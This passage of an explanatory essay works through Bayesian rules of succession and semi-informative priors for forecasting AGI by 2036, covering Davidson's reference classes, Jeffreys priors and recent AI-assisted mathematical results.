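With T and t both equal to 10, setting u to 10 gives Ada's 2/3 and setting it to 1 gives Byron's 11/21. As u shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches

T/(T + t)

This is Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule for a record without successes. Using it, the seismologists would put the chance of another quiet decade at 50%, whether they measured time in days or centuries. The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula from a different argument, discussed in a later section.

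### Why zero successes need special treatment

Sevilla and Erdil first tried a more direct solution. They modeled successes as arriving at an unknown average rate, λ, instead of dividing time into trials, and looked for a prior on λ that would stay the same if the unit of time changed. The only such prior is proportional to 1/λ. It gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, so a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year gets as much weight as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

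There are infinitely many such ranges, both towards zero and upwards, so the weights add up to infinity. This causes no problem if the data rule out both very high rates, as a long wait does, and rates close to zero, as a single success does. But a record of only failures can't rule out the low rates, because every sufficiently small chance fits it almost perfectly, as the table in the first section showed. The infinitely many tenfold ranges near zero therefore keep their weight and together outweigh all the others. The formula then gives a 100% chance of no success over any future period, which Sevilla and Erdil call absurd.

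They fix this by adding one virtual success. This multiplies the weight on each rate by the rate itself, so ranges closer to zero get less and less weight and their total weight becomes finite. The answer is again T/(T + t). They also derive it a third way, by considering hypotheses of the form "success comes after exactly k failures" and weighting each in proportion to 1/k². All these derivations assume that success will come eventually, so their agreement gives the rule less support than it seems to. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

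Forecasts from records with more successes depend much less on such choices. Sevilla and Erdil compared the scale-invariant prior with Laplace's rule for large earthquakes in Chile. Based on the last three earthquakes, the two methods gave a 62% and a 76% chance of another before 2030. Based on the last fourteen, they gave 56% and 60%.

### Recalculating the AGI forecast

For AGI, T is 70 years and t is 10, so the time-invariant rule gives a 70/80 chance of no success by the end of 2036, and so a 12.5% chance of success. The table compares this with Laplace's rule for several trial lengths.

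| Length of one trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years, as of 1956 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99% | 12.5% |
| Time-invariant rule | 100% | 12.5% |

The length of a trial barely changes the forecast for 2036, because even ten extra years add little to the 80 in the denominator. It matters more when the record is shorter. If the record starts in 2000, the forecast ranges from 22% with ten-year trials to 28% under the time-invariant rule.

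The middle column is more worrying. Laplace's rule gives the first trial an even chance of success whatever its length, so shorter trials make early success more probable. The time-invariant rule removes the dependence on units but takes this excessive optimism about 1956 to its limit. With no record, T is 0, and the rule makes success certain within any period, however short. Sevilla and Erdil therefore advise against using it when the period of observation is much shorter than the period to forecast. Their advice doesn't rule out a ten-year forecast from 70 years of failures, but the resulting 12.5% still includes any initial optimism that the failures have not removed.

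### The Jeffreys prior

Ignorance can be represented by priors other than the uniform one. A prior that is uniform over probabilities is not uniform over the odds, p/(1 − p), so its uniformity depends on the scale the forecaster chooses. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a prior that gives the same conclusions on either scale. For a repeated trial it is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does.

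In practice, this amounts to replacing Laplace's one virtual success and one virtual failure with half of each. The chance of success after n failures becomes

0.5/(n + 1)

The Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 0.5/71, or 0.7%, for 2027 and 6.4% for the ten years to the end of 2036. Both figures are about half of Laplace's, although both rules give the first year of the record a 50% chance. The Jeffreys prior gives the first ten years of the record an 82% chance. Its forecast for 2036 is lower than Laplace's because half a virtual success carries less weight than a whole one against the same 70 failures.

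The Jeffreys prior fits the record better, since it gave 70 straight failures a probability of 6.7%, compared with 1.4% under the uniform prior. But 6.7% is still low, and neither prior uses what people knew about research in 1956. Asking which prior better represents ignorance can't settle whether the chance of success by 2036 is nearer 6% or 12%.

### A test on unsolved conjectures

Checking the rule requires many forecasts, since a single first success is compatible with almost any probability. At the start of 2026, for example, the Riemann hypothesis had gone 166 years without a proof, and Laplace's rule would have given it a 1/168 chance, or 0.6%, of being solved that year. The proof that Alpöge announced that November, described in the first section, doesn't show that 0.6% was wrong, because the rule predicts that about one in 168 problems of that age will be solved each year.

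*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* (2023), on the blog Measure is unceasing, applies the rule to 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures. It bases each conjecture's chance of being solved only on its age, so a 20-year-old conjecture has a 1/22 chance of being solved in the next year. Its simulation of the whole list gave 90% ranges of 6 to 16 solutions within three years and 23 to 40 within ten. The three-year period ended in early 2026, but no result appears to be public.

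A count below the range would suggest that the rule's 50% starting chance is too high for mathematics. A count above it would be harder to interpret, because the rule assumes that the chance of a solution never changes, and AI has recently made some conjectures much easier to solve.

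## Setting a realistic chance for the first trial

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of the record. Davidson keeps the method behind them but lets the forecaster choose that figure. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior" because it uses a little outside knowledge, mainly that ambitious research projects tend to take a long time, but not knowledge of how AI works or how far it has come.

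The forecaster supplies four inputs. The starting date and the definition of a trial determine how many failures there have been. The AGI example uses 1956 and one calendar year. The first-trial probability is the chance of success given to the first trial. The number of virtual successes determines how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule amounts to a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success. Davidson's central estimate for AGI is 1/300, also with one virtual success.

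### The beta model

Laplace's uniform prior belongs to a family of curves called beta distributions. Each gives every possible value of p a weight proportional to

p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(f − 1)

Here v is the number of virtual successes and f is the number of virtual failures. The forecaster treats these as outcomes already seen when the record began. Neither has to be a whole number.

This family makes Bayes' rule easy to apply. A run of n failures multiplies the weight on each value of p by (1 − p)^n, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with f + n in place of f. The average value of p under a beta distribution is v/(v + f), the share of virtual observations that are successes. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

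v/(v + f + n)

Before any failures this is v/(v + f), which the forecaster has set to 1/N. So v + f equals vN, and dividing top and bottom by v gives

1/(N + n/v)

When N = 2, this is Laplace's 1/(n + 2) if v = 1 and the Jeffreys formula, 0.5/(n + 1), if v = 1/2.

The first-trial probability has a simple interpretation when v is 1. The chance that the first m trials all fail is

(N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) × … × (N + m − 2)/(N + m − 1) = (N − 1)/(N + m − 1)

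If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of at least one success in the first m trials is one half when m is N − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means an even chance of success within 299 trials, which for AGI is by the end of 2255.

After 70 failures, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/(300 + 70), or 1/370, which is about 0.27%. The chance of getting through the next ten years without it is

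369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

That leaves a 10/379 chance of success by the end of 2036, or 2.6%, compared with 12.3% under Laplace's rule. In 2021, with 16 years to go, Davidson got 16/379, or 4.2%, from the same inputs.

Choosing N also removes the dependence on the unit of time. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. With v = 1, N has to be 181 for one-year trials and 2,161 for one-month trials. The forecast for 2036 is 3.8% either way, or 10/260 with yearly trials and 120/3,120 with monthly ones.

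### Why 70 failures are weak evidence

A record of failures changes a forecast only to the extent that the forecaster found it surprising. Someone who gave AGI a 1/300 chance in the first year also gave 70 straight failures a probability of 299/369, or 81%. The table, which uses one virtual success throughout, shows how little such a forecaster has to revise their estimate.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 70 failures in a row | Ten-year forecast in 1956 | Ten-year forecast at the end of 2026 |
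|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 41% | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 0.99% | 0.93% |

Under Laplace's rule, the failures cut the ten-year forecast by a factor of more than seven. With a first-trial chance of 1/300, they cut it by less than a fifth, and with a chance of 1/1000 they barely change it.

Failures and initial pessimism are interchangeable in this model. With v = 1, someone who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures gives the next trial a 1/20 chance, as does someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen no trials. Both also have the same posterior, a beta distribution with one success and 19 failures, so they will update identically on any later results. After ten more failures, both will be at 1/30. Likewise, a forecaster who started at 1/300 in 1956 now has the same posterior as a newcomer who ignores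 the record and starts at 1/370.

### How firmly to hold the starting chance

Two forecasters can both put the first-trial probability at 1 in 100 but differ in how sure they are of it. With v = 10, about 95% of the prior's weight lies between roughly 1 in 200 and 1 in 60, which would suit someone who knew of many similar projects that had all proved about equally hard. With v = 0.1, half the weight lies below about 1 in 16,000, and a minority of the weight, on much higher values, raises the average to 1 in 100. This would suit someone who thought the task was either fairly easy or nearly hopeless.

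Davidson chooses between such priors by asking how far the forecaster should move after a run of failures. Starting from 1/100, 50 failures lower the next year's chance to 1/600 if v is 0.1. He considers this drop far too large, since 50 failures are unsurprising at a rate of 1/100. If v is 10, 100 failures lower the chance only to 1/110, which he considers too little because a run that long has only a 37% probability at that rate. After 100 failures, the chance is 1/200 with v = 1 and 1/300 with v = 0.5. He prefers values from 0.5 to 1 and would be surprised if many people wanted one far outside 0.5 to 2. These are judgements about what feels reasonable, and no data on past projects support them directly.

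The next table gives his results for the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as of the end of 2020. The last column repeats the calculation with failures up to the end of 2026.

| Virtual successes | Start at 1/100 | Start at 1/300 | Start at 1/1000 | Start at 1/300, updated to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.93% | 0.95% |
| 0.25 | 4.1% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
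| 1 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 11% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 13% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Raising v has a limited effect because, at most, it makes the forecaster ignore the failures. In the updated column, the forecast can never exceed 3.3%, the ten-year chance at a constant 1/300 a year. But as v approaches zero, so does the forecast.

The table somewhat exaggerates the importance of v, since a forecaster who changes it may also want to change N. Suppose the forecaster wants a roughly 50% chance of AGI within the first 100 years. This requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100 if v = 1, but closer to 1/50 if v = 0.5. In Davidson's figures, changing v alone lowers the forecast from 8.9% to 6.4%, while changing both lowers it only to 8.0%.

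Davidson rejects measuring firmness by the total number of virtual observations (successes plus failures) because the same total would mean different things at different starting chances. For example, with 20 virtual observations and a first-trial probability of 1/500, 20 real failures would halve the estimate to 1/1000, even though 20 straight failures would have a 96% probability if the true chance were 1/500 per trial.

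### Moving the starting date

An earlier starting date adds failures, which add n/v to the formula's denominator. They change the result a good deal if N is small and very little if N is large. The table again shows Davidson's forecasts for 2036 as of the end of 2020, with one virtual success, along with an updated column for the AGI example.

| Starting date | Start at 1/50 | Start at 1/100 | Start at 1/300 | Start at 1/1000 | Start at 1/300, updated to 2026 |
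|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.14% |

The choice of 1956 or 2000 as the start year matters little when the first-trial chance is 1/300, though it mattered a lot under Laplace's rule. The forecaster gave AGI a low chance in each of the 44 years between them, so leaving those years out discards little evidence.

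In the bottom row, failure alone seems to make AGI very unlikely because the row counts a year in the Bronze Age as a full trial. With the second section's weights for ancient years, the time before 1956 amounts to only 139 to 220 trials. Adding these to the AGI example lowers the forecast from 2.6% to between 1.7% and 1.9%, or from 12.3% to between 3.3% and 4.5% under Laplace's rule.

A forecaster who wants to count the trials before 1956 can keep 1956 as the starting date and raise N instead. Starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial chance of 1/100, and counting 139 failed trials before 1956, is the same as starting in 1956 with a chance of 1/239. If v is not 1, N rises by 139/v. A footnote in Davidson's study multiplies by v instead of dividing, but his example sets v to 1, so the result is unaffected.

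### Whether failure alone can justify a very low forecast

Davidson used results like these to conclude that a forecast below about 5% for 2036 must come mainly from a low starting chance. That threshold applied in 2021, when Laplace's rule with the weighted ancient years gave at least 5.3%. The rule now gives at least 3.3%, so a similar threshold today would be nearer 3%. In the model with v = 1 and a 1956 start, a forecast under 1% requires N to be above 921, which means the forecaster must have thought in 1956 that AGI had less than an even chance of arriving within 900 years.

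The conclusion also depends on the shape of the prior. For the forecaster in the first section who was evenly divided between yearly chances of 5% and 0.1%, the ten-year forecast in 1956 was 21%. After 70 failures it is 2.1%, so the forecast is now low mainly because of the failures. Someone in the 1960s might well have held such a prior if they couldn't decide between Simon's twenty-year prediction and the view that thinking machines were centuries away.

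Davidson himself gives a more extreme case in the comments on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*. He assigns a 20% probability to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. The failures are so unlikely under Laplace's rule that most of the probability shifts to impossibility, and he puts the resulting forecast for 2036 at 1.6%. An exact calculation gives 1.1% as of the end of 2020 and 0.7% as of the end of 2026.

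His conclusion therefore needs a qualification. Seventy failures can lower a forecast a long way if the forecaster began with substantial belief both that AGI was easy and that it was very hard or impossible. The failures eliminate the easy hypothesis, leaving the forecast implied by the hard one. In the two-hypothesis example, the forecast cannot fall below 1.0% however long the failures continue, because that floor comes from the forecaster's initial assumptions.

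The opposite complaint is that a low first-trial probability already includes the failures. A commenter on the forum post argues that people know AGI is "highly ambitious" only because nobody has built it in 65 years. A forecaster who lowers the starting chance for that reason and then lowers it again for the failures has counted them twice. Davidson replies that calling AGI highly ambitious would have been fair even in 1956, because it would allow people to automate nearly all labour. He accepts that the Dartmouth researchers' optimism is some reason for a higher starting chance. He also accepts that knowing about the failures may have influenced his preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, in which case the range is too low.

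If hindsight changed our estimate of the first-trial chance exactly as Bayes' rule would, the error would be small. Someone who should have started at 1/300 but used 1/370, and then counted the 70 failures again, would get 2.2% instead of 2.6%. But hindsight can distort the estimate by more than that. If a fair-minded observer in 1956 would have said 1/50, the forecast for success by 2036 should be 7.8%, three times the figure in the AGI example.

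### What "first trial" means

The reader mentioned in the second section who objected that a "first trial" is not clear-cut also had a deeper criticism of Davidson's model. This critic thinks the chance of achieving any particular invention is close to zero from the earliest attempts until the prerequisites are in place, after which success soon becomes almost inevitable. If so, we could infer nothing about 2027 from a probability for the first year of AI research.

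An opponent of the critic cited Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments and could have found a suitable one at any point. This looks much like a series of trials with a constant chance. The critic replied that Edison's tests took up only a short period at the end of a long history. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light however many tried, and others had been building short-lived or expensive electric lamps for decades before Edison. Both descriptions can be right. A constant chance is a reasonable approximation while people search among options once the prerequisites are in place, but it is much harder to defend over 70 years in which computers improved enormously.

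Davidson agrees that the early years are unrealistic and suggests starting the count later as a partial fix. If AGI was out of reach for the first ten years, the count can begin in 1966. In the AGI example, this raises the forecast only from 2.6% to 2.7%. It also replaces a gradual rise in the chance with a sudden jump.

His main reply is the one he gives for Laplace's rule, that the forecaster can drop the trials and judge the resulting distribution over the total time or effort that AGI will require. With N = 300 and v = 1, the probability that AGI takes more than t years from 1956 is

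299/(299 + t)

This gives a 19% chance that AGI takes 70 years or less, a 2.1% chance that it takes between 70 and 80, and a 79% chance that it takes longer. The record has ruled out the first possibility, so we divide 2.1% by the remaining 81% and get 2.6%, the same forecast as before. We reach it without referring to a first trial. The forecaster can also choose N without thinking about 1957. Deciding that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in its first century also leads to 1/300.

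This reply gives the first-trial probability a clear meaning, but it doesn't answer the critic's point about prerequisites. Davidson acknowledges that once the forecaster drops the trials, there is no particular reason to choose this family of distributions over any other. Every distribution in the family makes the first success most likely in the first year and less likely with each year after that, so none can represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070.

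Davidson expects that other reasonable distributions with comparable inputs would change the forecast by less than a factor of two. A simple check is to suppose that success was equally likely in every year from 1957 onwards, until the probability ran out. At 1/300 a year, 230 of the original 300 possible years remain, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/230, or 4.3%, which is within a factor of two of 2.6%. At 1/100 a year, only 30 possible years remain, and the chance is 33% instead of 5.6%.

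Davidson's own comparison understates this gap. For the equal-years case with a starting chance of 1/100, he multiplies 1/100 by 16 years to get 16%, without accounting for the 64 years that had already passed. Accounting for them gives 16/36, or 44%, against 8.9% for his model. He would not use the equal-years distribution without a reason to believe that AGI will arrive by a definite date, and few people have one. But his factor of two is reliable only when the starting chance is low. At 1/100, near the top of his range, the shape of the distribution can matter more than the number of virtual successes or the choice between 1956 and 2000.

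## Choosing reference classes and seeing how they drive the answer

Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 comes from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to AGI to supply a success rate. Any event belongs to many such groups, and their success rates differ. Building AGI, for example, is the goal of a scientific field, a hard problem in computer science, a step in the automation of work and, loosely, an ancient dream.

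In *The Logic of Chance*, John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary Englishman, John Smith, who has tuberculosis. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures are correct, but they lead to opposite predictions for Smith. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis in Madeira, if such statistics existed. This advice is little help for AGI, because the narrowest class contains only AGI, with its 70 failures, and every wider class includes projects that differ from it in ways that might matter.

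In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the problem arises even for people who don't share Reichenbach's view that probabilities are long-run frequencies. For example, someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can hold one probability of success given that AGI is a scientific field's goal, and another given that it is an ancient dream. Hájek answered that probabilities are always relative to some such condition. That explains why the two figures don't contradict each other, but the forecaster still has to decide which one to act on.

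### Turning a class into a starting chance

A forecaster who can't find one right class can use several. The steps are to list the plausible classes, estimate a success rate for each, correct that rate for cases missing from the record, weight the classes by their relevance to AGI, and report the spread of results along with any average. Davidson follows much the same procedure.

Data on a class often take the form "a share q of such goals succeeded within m years". In the previous section's model with one virtual success, the chance of success within the first m years is m/(N + m − 1). Setting this equal to q and solving for N gives

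N = 1 + m(1 − q)/q

Davidson demonstrates the procedure with invented figures. If researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years, N is 1 + 20 × 3, or 61, and the first-trial probability is 1/61. If fields reach 5% of their ambitious goals within 50 years, N is 951 and the probability is 1/951. If fewer than one technology per century automates as much work as AGI would, the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. A forecaster who sees AGI as many computer science problems rather than one might give the 1/61 little weight and settle on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

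His real analysis uses four classes. He chose them because he could get a number from each, not because they were the most relevant to AGI, and he considers all four arguments fairly weak.

### Ambitious goals of scientific fields

Davidson gives most weight to the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to develop. He calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it is eventually possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. The data are a list of successes in his supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*.

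| Achievement | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| From not knowing of the strong nuclear force to the atom bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| The relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins | 1927–1957 | 30 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| From no powered flight to a Moon landing | 1900–1969 | 69 |
| From the first general-purpose digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
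| The standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
| The periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 |
| Rapid reading and editing of DNA | 1927–2020 | 93 |
| From the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| From the first commercial steam engine to 80% of US power | 1712–1860 | 148 |

With the two DNA achievements counted separately, the list has 11 entries, a median of 75 years and a mean of 78. Davidson draws three first-trial probabilities from it. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, equivalent to a 50% chance of AGI within 50 years of effort. His conservative estimate is 1/300, equivalent to a 25% chance within a century. He also sets a floor of 1/3000, because he thinks it would be unreasonable to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of reaching a central aim in 100 years.

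The durations are less relevant than they look, because the list mostly measures how long large advances took to unfold, whereas the AGI forecast concerns a goal that a field announced at the outset. Solar panels already existed at the start of their 136 years, which were spent making them cheap and common. The same is true of steam engines and, to some extent, of computers. No one in 1895 set out to build the standard model. Davidson concedes that explicit goals may succeed less often than open-ended exploration. He adds that AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list and may require several separate breakthroughs.

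A worse problem is that the list includes only goals that people reached, so we can't infer from its median of 75 years what share of goals people reach. The next table keeps that median for the successes and varies the share.

| Share of such goals that ever succeed | Chance within 75 years | First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 1/76 | 6.5% |
| Half | 25% | 1/226 | 3.3% |
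| A quarter | 12.5% | 1/526 | 1.7% |
| A tenth | 5% | 1/1,426 | 0.7% |

Davidson cuts his conservative estimate by a factor of three to allow for this bias. In the table, that is equivalent to assuming that about half of all such goals eventually succeed. He has no count of failed fields to show that a half is a better assumption than a tenth. He does offer two reasons to think AGI resembles the successes, namely that experts consider it feasible and that researchers would not keep up a serious effort for decades if the project had no chance of success. The second reason is weak support for a starting chance, because nobody in 1956 knew that the effort would last, and because alchemists kept up theirs for centuries without success.

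Lists of successes also have a subtler bias towards short projects. A list compiled in 2020 can include a field that began in 1950 and took 30 years to reach its goal, but not one that began the same year and needs 150. Correcting for this requires data on unfinished projects, including how long each has been running.

### Technologies now under development

Davidson uses his next reference class, the transformative technologies that people are trying to build, including AI, to check whether the starting chance is too high. It would be too high if giving every such technology the same chance implied that several should arrive in the next ten years. Davidson supposes that fields were working on ten such technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade, which implies a first-trial probability below 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 lowers the ceiling to 1/300.

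The ceiling on a field's starting chance of success per year depends on how long the field has already been failing. If we expect 0.5 successes per decade among ten technologies, each has a 5% chance per decade. A starting chance of 1/100 per year falls to 5% per decade after about 90 years of failure. The ceiling would be 1/121 for a field that has failed for 70 years, as AI has, and 1/191 for a field just starting out.

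Davidson has very little confidence in the exact numbers, since both the ten technologies and the 0.5 are guesses. The 0.5 also comes close to assuming the answer, because someone who already expects AGI within ten years will expect more than 0.5 successes, which raises the ceiling.

### Developments that transformed work

Some people dismiss AGI as unrealistic because its effects would be so large. Davidson quantifies this objection by asking how often technological developments have transformed work and society to a comparable degree. AGI is only one way for such a transformation to happen, so its yearly chance should be lower than the chance of any such transformation. He assumes that there have been two such transformations, and that the chance of one in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. The resulting ceiling is 1/130, which corresponds to a 4.8% chance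 of AGI by 2036.

Most of that figure comes from the weighting. Without it, if the two transformations are farming and industrialisation, the rate is two in about 12,000 calendar years, or 1 in 6,000 a year. Counting only one transformation would roughly halve the ceiling, to 1 in 260. A forecaster who thinks nothing in history compares with AGI has a second record with no successes, and needs a prior for that record too.

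### Mathematical conjectures

Davidson considers mathematical conjectures the least informative class because resolving one is so unlike building AGI, but this class has the best data. The research group AI Impacts gathered conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020 (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*).

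Many of the conjectures were still open, so a simple average of the solution times would have been too short. AI Impacts used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that counts each open case up to its present age and then drops it. Suppose mathematicians proved one of five conjectures after 20 years and another after 60, while one is still open after 40 years and two are still open after 100. Four of the five stayed open past 20 years. Of the three known to be open just before 60 years, two stayed open past it. The estimated share still open after 60 years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. Averaging only the two solved conjectures would suggest that problems like these take 40 years.

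The curve for the real data closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. The chance of resolution in any one year is then

1 − 2^(−1/117) = 0.59%

or about 1/170.

An exponential curve also means that a conjecture's chance of being resolved in a given year stays the same as it ages. Under Laplace's rule that chance drops with every failed year, but the AI Impacts rate gives a 20-year-old conjecture the same 1/170 as one from the nineteenth century. If AGI were just another member of this class, its 70 failed years would be irrelevant, and its chance of arriving by 2036 would be 1 − 2^(−10/117), or 5.8%. Davidson instead uses 1/170 as a first-trial probability, which the 70 failures reduce to 1/240, lowering the forecast to 4.0%. That makes sense for a forecaster who is unsure whether AGI is as tractable as a typical conjecture, because each failure is then some evidence that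 it is less tractable.

Bergal lists several biases in the data. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate too high, or if it was especially hard, which would make the rate too low. Few conjectures reach the oldest ages, so the far end of the curve is uncertain. The fit omits the final point, at 750 years, because the estimated share still open there is zero and the spreadsheet function could not use a zero.

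### When the solvers changed

The rate of 1/170 describes problems that people worked on without anything like the AI of 2026. We can test that rate on a list chosen before the outcomes were known, the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. With a half-life of 117 years, the expected number of solutions by the end of 2025 was about one. One was solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003.

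Two of the remaining six problems were solved in 2026. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. On November 20 Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis described in the first section. Williams reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. At the old rate, the chance of at least one solution among the six that year was 3.5%, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 2,000.

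A half-life of 117 years leaves 37% of conjectures open after 167 years, so the age of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make its proof surprising. But the old rate can't explain so many results arriving together. Their common cause is clearly a new solver, a mathematician working with an AI model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he directed the search, starting in an easier setting, and that Claude supplied an important idea near the end.

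The change had been visible for about a year. A November 2025 paper by the mathematician Gómez-Serrano and his co-authors presented results they had obtained with AI. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he thinks an expert in the relevant area might have needed a few months for any one of them, while his team, often working outside its own areas, needed a day or two. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

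News of successes is a poor basis for a new rate, for the same reason that Davidson's list of 11 achievements is. Terence Tao, quoted in the April article, warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". OpenAI's October release is more useful because we know roughly how many problems the model was given. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced papers on about 9% of the problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute.

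At a rate of 1/170 a year, mathematicians would need about 16 years to resolve 9% of a set of conjectures. This comparison overstates the model's performance, because some of its papers report progress rather than full solutions, and many of the 4,000 problems had probably received far less attention than a conjecture listed on Wikipedia. But if only a quarter of the groups contained a full solution, the release would still match four years of resolutions at the old rate.

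So the AI Impacts figure described its period well but was a poor forecast for 2026. A forecaster could not have seen this coming from the data, since the curve fitted well and the rate had held for 25 years on an independent list. The error was to treat 1/170 as a property of conjectures alone, when it also depended on the people working on them.

Using the new rate instead of the old one would be no better. Two solutions among six problems in a year is a rate of 1/3, which would give AGI a 98% chance of success by 2036. But one year is a small sample, and a computer can check a proof line by line, while most of the work AGI would have to do can't be checked this way. The 2026 results are better evidence of how far AI has come than of how long ambitious projects take. They do make the other reference classes less reliable, though. People made all 11 achievements on Davidson's list without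 help from AI, and if AI speeds up AI research as it has sped up mathematics, past rates will be too low.

### Classes that the reviewers proposed

Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, which he lists without working out what they imply. One consists of "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, making gold cheaply from lead, and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last. If they had pursued each for 2,500 years, there would be one success in about 15,000 years of trying, and using that as a first-trial probability gives AGI a 0.07% chance by 2036. Keeping the same six ambitions but counting only from 1900, when science was better equipped to make a serious attempt, gives one success in 699 years and raises the forecast to 1.3%.

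The reviewers also suggested looking at the time between a technology's conception and its realisation. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s, and engineers built electronic ones in the 1940s. If that interval of about 108 years were typical, AGI would have a 5.3% chance by 2036. Their other example was flight, which took more than 2,000 years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Treating 2,300 years as typical gives 0.4%. These probabilities are so far apart that this reference class can't narrow the forecast by itself.

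A forecaster could also identify AGI with the point at which machines do 90% of present-day jobs, or with some level of world economic output. These classes replace a record of failures with a trend that can be measured before AGI arrives. For example, if automation removed 1% of the remaining jobs each year, reaching 90% would take about 230 years, and at 5% a year it would take about 45. The forecaster then has to predict the pace of automation and decide whether automating 90% of jobs would amount to AGI. "Hard business problems" was another suggested class, but it gives no rate without a list of problems.

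The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the study before its publication. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them and make readers search for them. The worry is fair here, because the figure of 1/300 depends on a threefold cut for selection bias, a guess that ten transformative technologies are in progress, and a judgement that history contains two transformations. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell which of these to dispute.

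### How far the choice moves the forecast

The table collects the first-trial probabilities and converts them into forecasts for the AGI example, using one virtual success and 70 failures from 1956.

| First-trial probability | Basis | Ten-year forecast in 1956 | Success by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Scientific goals, optimistic estimate | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | Technologies under development, looser ceiling | 9.2% | 5.6% |
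| 1/130 | Transformative developments, ceiling | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | Scientific goals, conservative estimate | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | Low end of Davidson's preferred range | 0.99% | 0.93% |
| 1/3000 | Scientific goals, floor | 0.33% | 0.32% |

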